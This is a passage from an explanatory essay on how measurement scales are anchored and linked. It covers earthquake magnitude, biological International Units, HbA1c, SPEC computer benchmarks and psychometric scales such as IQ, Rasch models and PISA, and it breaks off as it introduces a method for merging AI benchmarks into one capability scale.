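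M_L = log₁₀ A − log₁₀ A₀

Here A is the height of the trace in millimetres and A₀ is the height the standard earthquake would produce at the same distance. Richter's example is a trace of 5 mm at 225 km. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70 and the table gives −3.68, so the magnitude is 4.38. Each whole step up the scale means a trace ten times as high.

Richter had hoped only to separate large, moderate and small shocks, but his method did much better. Six readings of one earthquake, at distances from 39 to 345 km, gave magnitudes between 3.13 and 3.54. One instrument regularly read about 0.40 too high, so he subtracted that amount from its results. He still called the definition "in part arbitrary" and would have preferred a scale in physical units, but the data were too poor for one.

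Richter's scale failed for the largest earthquakes. His instruments responded mainly to waves that take about a second per cycle and are a few kilometres long. When hundreds of kilometres of fault break, the ground moves further and more slowly, but the one-second waves hardly get stronger. Kanamori, in *The energy release in great earthquakes*, explains that a magnitude scale saturates when the rupture is longer than the waves used to measure it. Hanks and Kanamori (1979), in *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, put the limit of Richter's scale near 7. Seismologists also had a scale based on slower surface waves, with about 20 seconds per cycle, which saturated near 8.3. Richter had noticed in 1935 that strong earthquakes put more of their energy into slow waves, but he expected this to make their magnitudes too high.

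By the 1970s seismologists could estimate a physical quantity that has no such ceiling, the *seismic moment*:

M₀ = μ × S × D

In this formula μ is the rigidity of the rock, S is the area of fault that broke and D is the average distance it slipped. Kanamori connected the moment to the old scale through energy. For shallow earthquakes the energy released as waves is roughly M₀ / 20,000, and an older formula related energy in ergs to surface-wave magnitude by log₁₀ E = 1.5M + 11.8. Combining the two gives log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5M + 16.1, which Hanks and Kanamori rearranged as:

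M = ⅔ log₁₀ M₀ − 10.7

The moment is in dyne-centimetres, an older unit equal to a ten-millionth of a newton-metre. Other researchers had fitted the moment directly to surface-wave magnitudes between 5 and 7½, and to Richter's magnitudes between 3 and 7, and had found almost the same equation both times. Seismologists could therefore adopt the new scale without changing most published magnitudes much.

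The old scales greatly understated the size of the Chilean earthquake of 22 May 1960. In *Focal process of the great Chilean earthquake May 22, 1960*, Kanamori and Cipar compared a long-period record from Pasadena with calculated records for various faults. They estimated that 160,000 square kilometres of fault had slipped by an average of 24 metres, which gave a moment of 2.7 × 10³⁰ dyne-centimetres. The logarithm is 30.43, two thirds of that is 20.29, and subtracting 10.7 gives a magnitude of 9.6. Seismologists usually quote 9.5, because estimates of the moment vary. On the surface-wave scale, the earthquake was about 8.3, almost the same as the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 at 8¼. Hanks and Kanamori put San Francisco at 7.7 on the new scale, with a moment nearly 700 times smaller than Chile's.

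The two scales agree on average but can differ for individual earthquakes. The 1940 Imperial Valley earthquake has a magnitude of 6.4 on Richter's scale and 7.0 on the moment scale, because it produced unusually weak one-second waves for its size. One-second waves shake low, stiff buildings hard, so an engineer designing such a building might reasonably care about the smaller figure.

Seismologists now use several magnitude scales. *Magnitude Types*, a table from the US Geological Survey (USGS), ranks more than a dozen methods and gives priority to moment magnitude where the data allow it. Seismologists still use Richter's method for small earthquakes. *Magnitude and Intensity*, from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN), notes that the later scales had to agree with Richter's because his came first. In October 2005 the international seismological association, IASPEI, adopted standard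 procedures for the main scales, according to USGS's *The new IASPEI standards for determining magnitudes from digital data* (2012). Agencies can still process the same recordings differently, so the International Seismological Centre (ISC) uses one automatic procedure to remeasure the waves from earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and above.

### Biological medicines

Pharmacists can measure out aspirin by weight, but weight is a poor guide to the strength of many medicines made from living things. In *Applying the science of measurement to biology*, Coxon, Longstaff and Burns (2019) explain that cells finish large molecules in slightly different ways, so a milligram of a protein from one manufacturer may be more active than a milligram from another. Doctors had this problem in the 1890s with diphtheria antitoxin, a horse serum that Emil von Behring had found could treat the disease. Its strength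 varied widely from batch to batch. *International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* reports that an attempt to make it in England produced a serum that did not work.

Paul Ehrlich, who worked with Behring, proposed keeping one batch of serum as a standard and measuring the strength of every other batch against it. If the standard contains 100 units per millilitre and a new serum gives the same protection when diluted twice as far, the new serum contains 200. The unit is arbitrary and is defined only by the activity of the stored batch.

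The World Health Organization (WHO) now runs this system, and its *International Units* appear on the labels of many vaccines, hormones and clotting factors. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, prepares and distributes more than 95% of the standards through its National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC). The MHRA offers more than 450 standards and sent over 110,000 vials or ampoules to 81 countries in a year, according to its *100 years of protecting patients through biological standards for medicines*.

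Each ampoule is used up once opened, so the stock of every standard eventually runs low. NIBSC then prepares a new batch and asks many laboratories to measure it against the old one. *Establishment of the World Health Organization 2nd International Standard for Factor XI* (Wilmot, Hockley and colleagues, 2017) describes one such study. Factor XI is a protein that helps blood to clot, and the standard is used to diagnose people who lack the protein and to label the products that treat them. NIBSC pooled donated plasma, freeze-dried it and filled 6,000 ampoules. It sent samples to 29 laboratories in 11 countries, including hospitals, manufacturers and regulators, which together used 13 reagents. Each laboratory received the new material twice under different codes, so that the organisers could check whether its results were consistent.

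The laboratories measured the new material against the old standard and found an average of 0.71 units per ampoule. Their results varied by 1.8% after the organisers excluded one outlier. They also measured it against plasma they had collected locally. The average was almost the same, at 0.72, but the results varied by 7.2%, so sharing a standard cut the disagreement to a quarter.

WHO's expert committee adopted the value of 0.71 in 2016. From then on, the contents of the new ampoules defined the unit, and any error in the comparison became part of the definition. NIBSC therefore states no uncertainty for a replacement standard and acknowledges that the new unit is not formally traceable to the first. Small errors can add up over several replacements. In April 2026 WHO established its seventh plasma standard for factor VIII, another clotting protein, according to NIBSC's *New standards established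 at WHO Expert Committee on Biological Standardisation April meeting* (2026). Six replacements that each shifted the unit by 1% would have moved it by about 6% if all the shifts went the same way, and typically by about 2.4% if they were random.

Insulin shows how a field can move from an arbitrary unit to one defined by mass. In 1922 researchers in Toronto proposed defining the unit as the amount of extract that lowered the blood glucose of a healthy two-kilogram rabbit by 45%, according to *On the occasion of the centennial of insulin therapy (1922–2022)*. Rabbits differ, so British scientists replaced the animal with a stored standard sample of insulin in 1925. Chemists later learned to purify and identify the molecule, and one unit is now 0.0347 mg of human insulin, according to *Development of insulin and its pharmacology and perioperative use*. Patients still count their doses in units.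 IUPAC, the international union of chemists, recommends using moles wherever chemists can identify the molecule and labelling the remaining units "arbitrary".

A standard is most useful if it arrives before laboratories have results in their own units, which is difficult in an emergency. In 2020 the developers of three COVID-19 vaccines published average antibody levels, four weeks after the first dose, of 157, about 657 and 5,382. In *WHO International Standard for evaluation of the antibody response to COVID-19 vaccines*, Knezevic, Mattiuzzo and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody could tell which vaccine had produced the stronger response, because each team had used its own test and units. WHO established a standard that December, after 44 laboratories had examined it with 125 methods. The laboratories' results for virus-blocking antibodies agreed much better when expressed relative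 to the standard. Months earlier, NIBSC had distributed a provisional sample from one recovered patient. It later measured that sample against the official standard, so more than 250 users could convert their existing results.

The standard did less for commercial tests that detect whether antibodies bind to part of the virus. *Harmonization of Determination of SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies* reviews a comparison in which the standard improved agreement on average, but the researchers still judged the tests not interchangeable. A shared unit cannot reconcile tests that measure different things. Some of these tests detect antibodies to one viral protein and others to another, and a person can have a lot of one kind and little of the other.

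### HbA1c

Glucose in the blood gradually attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. These cells live for about four months, so the proportion of haemoglobin with glucose attached reflects a person's average blood glucose over the past two or three months. Doctors use one form of this glucose-bound haemoglobin, called *HbA1c*, to monitor diabetes.

In the 1980s laboratories measured HbA1c in several ways. Some separated haemoglobin by electric charge, and others used antibodies or chemicals that bind to sugar. Some reported HbA1c alone, and others included related compounds. Results for the same blood could differ by several percentage points. This became a serious problem in 1993, when a large American trial, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, reported that intensive treatment greatly reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Patients on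 that treatment averaged an HbA1c of about 7%, compared with about 9% for the others. Doctors now had a reason to aim for 7%, but a result of 7% from their own laboratory might not be equivalent to 7% in the trial.

The US National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), which began in 1996, made the trial's method the reference standard. A network of reference laboratories preserves that method. Manufacturers of commercial tests measure a set of patients' blood samples and compare their results with a reference laboratory's. If enough of the results agree closely, the manufacturer receives a one-year certificate. Tests can use any chemistry, provided the final number is close to what the trial's laboratory would have reported.

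The trial's method was known to count some other compounds as HbA1c. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) therefore defined HbA1c chemically, as haemoglobin with glucose attached to one particular end of its beta chain. In the IFCC's reference method, an enzyme cuts off the last six amino acids at that end, and an instrument such as a mass spectrometer measures what proportion of the fragments carry glucose. Laboratories calibrate the method with mixtures of pure HbA1c and pure ordinary haemoglobin in known proportions, which makes the results traceable to the SI.

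The better method gave lower numbers. A patient at 7.0% on the American scale has only 5.3% on the new one, and might mistake the change for an improvement. The IFCC avoided the confusion by expressing its results in millimoles per mole, or parts per thousand. The two networks measured the same blood samples and fitted an equation to the results:

NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

For a patient at 53 mmol/mol, the equation gives 0.09148 × 53 + 2.152, or 7.0%. Britain now reports mmol/mol and the United States reports percentages, but doctors in both countries can use the evidence from the 1993 trial. The two networks regularly compare samples to check that the equation still holds.

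The equation adds 2.152, so ratios on the American scale are misleading, as they are in Celsius. Someone at 106 mmol/mol has twice as much HbA1c as someone at 53, but the American figures are 11.8% and 7.0%, a ratio of 1.7.

Both networks depend on *commutability*, the requirement that a reference sample behave in every test as a patient's sample does. Suppose a laboratory's instrument gives correct results for fresh blood. The laboratory checks it with a freeze-dried sample that has an assigned value of 7.0%, but drying has altered the sample and the instrument reads 7.6%. If the technician then adjusts the instrument to read 0.6 percentage points lower, every patient's result will be too low. Another laboratory, using different chemistry, might read 7.0% and make no adjustment. The two laboratories would then give different results for the same patient, which the reference sample was meant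 to prevent. Fresh blood avoids this problem, but it does not keep for long and is awkward to ship.

Standardised laboratories can also agree on a number that is misleading for a particular patient. If a disease destroys a person's red blood cells early, glucose has less time to attach to them, and HbA1c is low for that person's average glucose. For most patients, laboratories agree closely enough that doctors have been able to diagnose diabetes from the test since about 2010, using a threshold of 6.5% (48 mmol/mol).

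### Computer speed

In the 1980s computer makers advertised speed in millions of instructions per second. The figure was a poor measure of useful work, because one processor may need several instructions for a task that another does in one. Makers also quoted results on small artificial programs. In 1988 several workstation manufacturers founded what became the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to agree on a fairer test. Its first suite, released in 1989, contained ten programs, most drawn from real work, such as a compiler and a circuit simulator.

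SPEC measured how long each program took and divided this into the time taken by a reference machine, the VAX-11/780, a popular computer from 1977. If the VAX needed 1,000 seconds and the new machine needed 50, the ratio was 20. To combine the ten ratios, SPEC used their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product. An ordinary average would have let the choice of reference machine decide the ranking, as an invented example with two programs shows:

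| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Times on the two programs | 50 s, 20 s | 25 s, 50 s |
| Ratios if the reference takes 100 s and 100 s | 2, 5 | 4, 2 |
| Ordinary average | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Geometric mean | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| Ratios if the reference takes 200 s and 50 s | 4, 2.5 | 8, 1 |
| Ordinary average | 3.25 | 4.5 |
| Geometric mean | 3.16 | 2.83 |

Machine A is ahead on the ordinary average with one reference machine and behind with the other. A is 12% ahead on the geometric mean with both. However, the geometric mean does not correspond to the time any real set of jobs would take.

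One of the ten programs, matrix300, multiplied large tables of numbers and spent nearly all its time in a tiny piece of code. Compiler writers found a way to rearrange that code so that the data stayed in the processor's fast memory, and some machines then ran the program about nine times as fast. A ninefold gain on one program raises the geometric mean of all ten by about 25%, even if the other nine run no faster. The technique was useful for similar calculations, but most buyers ran other kinds of software. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite, in 1992.

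SPEC also tightened its rules, requiring manufacturers to publish the compiler settings behind each score and forbidding optimisations that work only on its own programs. In 2024 it marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because an Intel compiler included optimisations based on advance knowledge of one program and its data. Publishing the settings lets competitors look for such tricks, though in this case thousands of scores had appeared before SPEC acted.

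A SPEC ratio has no maximum, so manufacturers can keep improving their scores, but the programs still go out of date. Newer computers run them too quickly to time well, or the programs fit entirely in a processor's fast memory, which real applications do not. SPEC has therefore retired whole suites, replacing its 1992 suite in 1995 and later ones in 2000, 2006 and 2017. New suites have brought new programs and sometimes a new reference machine, and SPEC offers no formula for converting old scores into new ones. Someone comparing computers from 1995 and 2015 has to find machines that ran two successive suites and use their results to estimate how the scores relate.

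### Replacing the anchor

| | What anchors the scale | Who keeps it | What happens when the anchor changes | What users gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake magnitude | At first a particular seismograph, now seismic moment | IASPEI sets procedures, and agencies such as USGS apply them | The new formula roughly matches the old magnitudes where both work | Comparable records, and a scale that separates the largest earthquakes |
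| International Units | The activity of a stored preparation | WHO, with laboratories such as NIBSC | Many laboratories measure the new batch against the old one | Consistent doses from different manufacturers |
| HbA1c | At first one trial's method, now a chemically defined molecule | NGSP and IFCC networks | An equation converts between the two scales | Treatment targets and a diagnosis that hold across laboratories |
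| SPEC scores | A set of programs and a reference machine | An industry consortium | A new scale begins | Comparisons based on realistic programs under published conditions |

Seismologists and diabetes researchers preserved their old results by measuring the same things on both scales before they switched. This was very useful for HbA1c, because without a conversion, patients' results could not have been compared with those of the trial that their targets were based on. Conversion works less well when two scales respond to different properties, as the Imperial Valley earthquake and the COVID-19 tests show. SPEC has a similar problem. When its programs change, one machine's score may rise more than another's, so a single conversion formula would be wrong for many machines.

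SPEC also had to deal with manufacturers who could change their products to suit the test, a problem seismologists don't have. Makers of blood tests can do this too, and the NGSP encourages it, because adjusting a test to agree on fresh blood from patients also improves the results patients receive. But tuning a compiler to matrix300 improved the score far more than it improved most customers' computing. AI developers are in a similar position to the compiler writers, since they can train a model on problems like those in a benchmark. How much the model's other work improves depends on how closely the benchmark resembles that work.

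## Has psychometrics built true scales of ability?

SPEC starts a new scale whenever it replaces its programs. Makers of school and intelligence tests replace their questions far more often, because questions leak and go out of date. Although different people take each version, test makers have kept scores comparable for decades, well enough to rank people and track a country's average. Psychologists and physicists have argued since the 1930s about whether the scores also have equal steps, as degrees Celsius do.

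### A position in a population

Early intelligence tests compared a child's performance with the average performance of children of different ages. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a mental age of 8, and 8 / 6 × 100 gave an intelligence quotient (IQ) of 133. This ratio makes little sense for adults, because a bright 30-year-old does not perform like an average 40-year-old. In 1939 the American psychologist David Wechsler instead based IQ on a person's position among people of the same age.

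To find that position, a publisher gives the test to a representative sample, often about 2,000 people, and works out what share of each age group falls below each raw score. It then finds the matching point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average. Someone who does better than 84% of their age group is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115. Someone who does better than about 97.7% has an IQ of 130.

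The publisher takes only the order of the raw scores from the sample, then chooses to fit them to a bell curve. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal because of that choice, so they aren't evidence that the gaps in ability are equal.

An IQ score also depends on when the publisher tested its sample. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn collected studies in which the same people had taken an older and a newer test. They usually scored higher on the older one, because it compared them with an earlier and weaker sample. Flynn estimated that Americans had gained about 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. Researchers found similar gains in many other countries, though scores have since fallen in a few. Publishers correct for this *Flynn effect* by testing a new sample every decade or two and setting its average to 100.

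Old norms can change a decision about a person. If average scores rise by 0.3 points a year, someone who scores 73 against a sample tested twenty years ago would score about 67 against a current one. In 2002 the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disability, which psychologists usually diagnose partly from an IQ of about 70 or below. Lawyers in such cases have argued over whether to correct a defendant's score for the age of the norms.

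### The Rasch model

Norming describes people relative to each other but does not relate them to the questions. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who worked on reading tests for schoolchildren, published a model in 1960 that puts both on one scale. Suppose a person's ability is a positive number A, a question's difficulty is a positive number D, and the odds of a correct answer are A / D. If the ability is twice the difficulty, the odds are 2 to 1 and the person has a two-thirds chance of getting the question right. In general:

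P(correct) = (A / D) / (1 + A / D)

Psychometricians usually work with the logarithms of A and D, which turns the ratio into a difference. Calling these logarithms "ability" and "difficulty" gives the usual form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

When ability equals difficulty, the odds of a correct answer are exp(0), or 1 to 1, and the chance is 50%. When ability is 1 unit higher than difficulty, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the chance is 73%. When it is 2 units higher, the odds are 7.4 to 1 and the chance is 88%. The unit is the *logit*, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question in the test.

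The model allows psychometricians to compare the difficulty of two questions without knowing anyone's ability. Suppose 300 students solve only question 1 and 100 solve only question 2. For a student of any ability, the odds of solving only question 1 rather than only question 2 are exp(difficulty₂ − difficulty₁), because ability cancels out. The odds here are 3 to 1, so question 2 is harder by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 logits. A stronger class would have fewer students who solved only one question, but the ratio should still be close to 3.

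The cancellation depends on several assumptions. A single ability must account for the differences between students. Among students of equal ability, getting one question right must not make getting another right more likely. And the chance of success must rise with ability along the same curve for every question, shifted left or right according to difficulty.

### Chess ratings

Chess players use almost the same formula. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960. In its modern form:

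expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The opponent takes the place of the question. One logit corresponds to about 174 rating points, so a player rated 1674 should score 73% against one rated 1500, and a player rated 1847 should score 88% against the same opponent.

After each game, the system adjusts each player's rating by a constant times the difference between their actual and expected scores. With a commonly used constant of 20, the player rated 1674 gains about 5 points for beating the player rated 1500 and loses about 15 for losing to them.

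Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. If a federation added 500 points to every member's rating, the predictions for games between its members would stay the same. Two groups of players who never meet can therefore both average 1500 even if one is much stronger, and their ratings become comparable only once some players from one group play some from the other. Elo ratings also have an advantage over most tests because a chess rating is meant only to predict who wins at chess, while a mathematics score usually has to represent more than the chance of answering similar questions.

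### Questions with different slopes

Real questions rarely share one curve. On some, the success rate climbs steeply from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of ability, and on others it rises slowly. A two-parameter model gives every question its own slope:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This usually fits the answers better, and the test's makers can keep questions that the Rasch model would make them throw away. However, a logit no longer has the same effect on every question. Take a steep question with slope 2 and difficulty 0.5, and a shallow one with slope 0.5 and difficulty 0:

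| Student's ability | Steep question | Shallow question |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 38% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |

One more logit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4 on the steep question but by only 1.6 on the shallow one. The steep question is harder than the shallow one for the weaker student and easier for the stronger student, so the two questions have no single order of difficulty.

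A student's ability also no longer cancels out when psychometricians compare two questions. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, point out that psychometricians usually have to assume a distribution of ability in the population, often a bell curve. Students with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates, because steep questions carry more weight. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, note that the same can happen to two AI models with equal accuracy.

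### Linking tests through shared questions

Two tests with different questions can share a scale if some questions appear in both. Suppose a school tests one class and sets its average ability to 0. Three of the questions come out with difficulties of −0.5, 0.3 and 1.1 logits. A year later, another class takes a new test that includes the same three questions. That class's average is also set to 0, and the three difficulties come out as −0.9, −0.1 and 0.7. The questions have not changed, so the drop of 0.4 in each means the second class is 0.4 logits more able on average. Adding 0.4 to every ability and difficulty from the second test puts both tests on the first test's scale.

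The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) uses shared questions to test 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025 (Cormann, 2026, *International launch of PISA 2025*).

The item response models behind PISA do not supply a unit, so the organisers had to choose one. According to OECD's *Annex A1. The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, they set the average score of students in OECD countries to 500 and the standard deviation to 100 in the year each subject was first the main focus (2000 for reading, 2003 for mathematics and 2006 for science). They have kept later tests on the same scale by reusing unpublished questions, called *trend items*. In 2022, 74 of the 234 mathematics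 questions were trend items.

OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the link works. The statisticians first fixed the difficulty and slope of each trend question at their 2018 values, and used these to estimate the values for the new questions. They then checked how well every question fitted in each of 116 combinations of country and language. A question can misfit in some groups because, for example, its translation makes it easier. They gave misfitting questions separate values for the groups concerned, or dropped them there if the misfit was severe.

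Shared questions never agree perfectly on how far to shift the scale. If the third question in the school example had dropped by 0.7 instead of 0.4, the shift would depend on which questions the school trusted. PISA publishes this uncertainty as a *link error*. The statisticians score the same students' answers with the older and the newer question values and compare the averages for each country:

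(link error)² = (1 / G) × Σ (mean₁ − mean₂)²

Here G is the number of countries, and mean₁ and mean₂ are a country's averages under the two sets of values. If four countries' averages differ by −2, 3, −1 and 0 points, the squares add up to 14. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a link error of about 1.9 points.

PISA's published link error for mathematics between 2012 and 2015 was about 3.5 points. In 2015 most countries moved from paper to computers, and PISA replaced the Rasch model with one that allows items to have different slopes. Suppose a country's average fell by 8 points between those years, and sampling gave each average a standard error of 2.5 points. From sampling alone, the standard error of the change is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points, and the fall looks statistically significant. Including the link error raises the standard error to 5.0 points, and the fall is no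 longer statistically significant.

PISA keeps its scale fixed, so it can show a decline that would be hidden if it reset each new average to the same number, as IQ publishers do with 100. In 2025 the OECD averages were 482 in science, 463 in mathematics and 461 in reading, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Reading had fallen by 14 points since 2022 and mathematics by 9.

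### Scales that span school grades

Schools also want to know how much a pupil learns from one year to the next. An eight-year-old and a twelve-year-old cannot usefully take the same test, so publishers link the tests for different grades into a *vertical scale*. The tests for grades 3 and 4 share some questions, those for grades 4 and 5 share others, and so on. Errors build up along the chain, as they do when WHO replaces one biological standard with another. The subject also changes, since mathematics is mostly arithmetic in grade 3 and includes algebra by grade 8.

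Even a perfect chain would not settle how fast pupils learn. The Rasch model has two equivalent forms, one with differences and one with ratios, and they give opposite answers in this invented example:

| Grade | Typical ability in logits | Gain | Same ability in ratio form (A) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | | 1.0 | |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 11.0 | 5.0 |

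Learning slows down when ability is measured in logits and speeds up when it is measured in ratio form. Both scales predict exactly the same chance of success for every pupil on every question, so no set of answers could show which is right.

American test publishers ran into a version of this problem in the 1980s, when many of them replaced a method devised by the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone with item response theory. Pupils' scores tended to spread out in higher grades on the older scales but often bunched together on the newer ones. Whether weak pupils seemed to be falling behind or catching up could therefore depend on the publisher's statistical method.

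Findings about inequality also depend on the choice of scale. In 2013 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang re-examined American data in which the gap in reading scores between Black and white children widened in the first years of school. They stretched and squeezed the scales in plausible ways that kept every child in the same order. In one data set the gap then narrowed instead of widening, and in another most of the early widening disappeared.

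Students aged about 15 typically gain about 20 PISA points in a year of school, so the 9-point fall in mathematics amounts to a little under half a year of learning. This conversion is rough, and the OECD warns against applying it mechanically to differences between countries.

### The physicists' objection

A British Association committee prompted Stevens to classify scales. It was discussing sensations such as loudness, but its arguments apply equally to ability. The committee was led by the physicist Allan Ferguson, and its members came from the Association's physics and psychology sections. Many of the physicists took their idea of measurement from their colleague Norman Campbell.

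*Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) explains that Campbell required every arithmetical statement to rest on an experiment. Objects must fall into a consistent order, and there must be some way of adding them. With a balance, an experimenter can call one weight 1, find another that balances it, then put both in one pan and call whatever balances the pair 2. Two weights of 2 balance a weight of 4, so "four times as heavy" describes a result observed on the balance. Mathematical ability can't be added this way, because nobody can combine two weak mathematicians to make a strong one.

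The physicist John Guild thought that using the word "measurement" for psychologists' methods destroyed its meaning. The final report of 1940 was less absolute. It said that some members, and perhaps all, might change their minds if new facts emerged, but that no experimental method in general use could establish those facts. *Fundamental Measurement, Sensation Differences, and the British Controversy on Psychological Measurement, 1910–1940* describes the outcome as a deadlock.

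Campbell's requirement of direct addition is too strict as a general test of whether something is a quantity. Temperature fails it, because mixing two buckets of water at 20 °C does not produce water at 40 °C. Physicists instead established that temperature is a quantity through laws connecting it to heat and work. Psychologists had no comparable laws for ability.

### Quantity without addition

In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed how to find evidence that an attribute is a quantity even when amounts of it can't be added directly. Their theory of *conjoint measurement* applies when two factors together produce outcomes that we can at least rank. In a test, the factors are a student's ability and a question's difficulty, and the outcome is the chance of success. The theory gives conditions that the ranking must satisfy if ability and difficulty combine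 by addition or subtraction.

The best-known condition is *double cancellation*. These invented success rates break it:

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Ben | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Cleo | 45% | 70% | 80% |

The students come in the same order on every question, and the questions come in the same order for every student. Ben does better on the hard question than Ana does on the medium one, so his lead over Ana must be larger than the step in difficulty from medium to hard. Cleo does better on the medium question than Ben does on the easy one, so her lead over Ben must be larger than the step from easy to medium. Adding the two leads shows that Cleo's lead over Ana must be larger than the step from easy to hard. Cleo should therefore do better on the hard question than Ana does on the easy one, but she scores 45% and Ana scores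 60%.

No choice of abilities and difficulties fits this table, however we rescale the percentages without changing their order. The students can be ranked, but their abilities cannot be quantities that combine with difficulty in this simple way. A researcher can therefore run a test that could give evidence against ability being a quantity, which the committee had thought impossible with the methods of 1940.

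### Michell's charge and the replies

Psychometricians have seldom run such tests. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), Michell distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to estimate how much of it someone has. He argues that psychologists took on the second task and skipped the first, helped by Stevens's broad definition of measurement. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he calls this pathological because the field accepted the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantitative without seriously testing it, and then ignored that it had not done so.

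Borsboom and Mellenbergh think Michell is right to question the many psychological studies that add up item scores and call the total a measurement. They also accept that classical test theory, the older approach that treats a score as a true value plus random error, is largely untestable. But they argue that item response models can be tested, because researchers routinely compare them with data and often reject them. No experiment can test whether an ability is quantitative separately from assumptions about the shape of the curve or the number of abilities involved, but scientists in every field test hypotheses together.

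Michell was not persuaded, and replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) that he was criticising psychometricians, not their models. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he added that a good fit proves little when test makers start with a pool of questions and discard the ones that fit badly. With enough effort, he argued, they could assemble a test to fit almost any model.

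PISA's statisticians tested whether the old and new mathematics questions of 2022 measured one ability or two. A one-ability model achieved 99.8% of the improvement in fit over a baseline that a two-ability model did. This is good evidence for a single mathematics scale. But both models treated ability as a quantity, so comparing them could not have shown that students' abilities can only be ranked. The statisticians also adjusted or dropped individual questions that fit poorly.

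Defenders of the Rasch model have a more direct reply. In 1979 Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer argued that the model is a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. If the model holds, the true success rates must satisfy double cancellation. The Rasch supporters who run the website that reproduces Reese's text make a similar point, noting beside the committee's verdict that it came before the Rasch model. They think a question that doesn't fit the model is a faulty instrument, and discard it as a thermometer maker would discard a tube of uneven width. That is reasonable if the remaining questions predict answers that weren't used to choose them. Otherwise, discarding questions may hide the evidence against the model.

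Borsboom and Mellenbergh do not think ability has to pass this test. A question might tempt clever students into an overcomplicated answer, making it harder than another question for them but easier for everyone else. These two questions would break double cancellation, yet intelligence could still be a real quantity. They also consider it extremely unlikely that any set of questions has exactly equal slopes. Their argument defends the hypothesis that ability is a quantity against failed tests, but it also removes one of the few ways to support that hypothesis. Rasch supporters keep the strict test, so they have to give up many questions.

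Michell also finds it odd that the logit depends on people answering inconsistently. If testers could remove every distraction, slip and lucky guess, each student would solve every question below a certain difficulty and none above it. This pattern, called a Guttman scale, gives only an order, so the perfected test would have no unit. One possible answer is that some inconsistency is part of the ability itself. In chess, for example, how often a player blunders is part of how good the player is.

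Michell's most demanding request is for a theory of the test questions. Psychologists can sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but not what would make it require exactly twice the ability. Susan Embretson, a leading psychometrician whom Michell quotes, accepts that for traits like ability "there is no natural metric". She defends the Rasch scale on practical grounds, since a given interval always has the same meaning for the odds of solving a question. This is a fair description of what a logit measures, and it is enough for many purposes, but it does not establish that a student who moves from 0 to 1 logit has learned as much as one who moves from 1 to 2.

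### What standardised testing achieved

Most decisions based on tests require only a ranking or a threshold. A university choosing 100 students needs to know who did best, and a licensing board needs to know who reached the required standard. Neither needs to know whether the steps between scores are equal, but both need a score to mean the same thing on different dates and different sets of questions. Linking provides that consistency. It also makes adaptive tests possible, in which a computer gives harder questions to students who are doing well and still scores everyone on the same scale.

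PISA uses the same freedom to save time. Each student answers only some of the questions, and statisticians combine the answers to estimate results for whole countries. The estimates for individual students are too uncertain to use as marks, and the OECD warns against drawing conclusions about single students from them. The OECD's *Annex B1. Results for countries and economies* also flags some national reading results from 2022 because the statisticians could not establish a strong link to the international scale.

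Scores on the scale also correlate with outcomes years later. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Switzerland followed students who took the first PISA tests in the early 2000s. According to the OECD, in all four countries, students with higher scores at 15 were more likely to have reached a higher level of education by 25, and less likely to be out of both work and education. Family background accounts for some of this, since students from richer homes tend to do better both on the test and afterwards.

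## Can many benchmarks be merged into one scale?

PISA can compare students who took different tests because the tests share some questions. AI benchmarks rarely share questions, but the same models are often tested on several of them, which can provide the link instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this overlap to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI, where Ho and Denain work, publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

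### The method

One formula predicts every score:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so the formula is the two-parameter model from psychometrics, with a whole benchmark replacing a single question and an average score replacing the chance of a correct answer.

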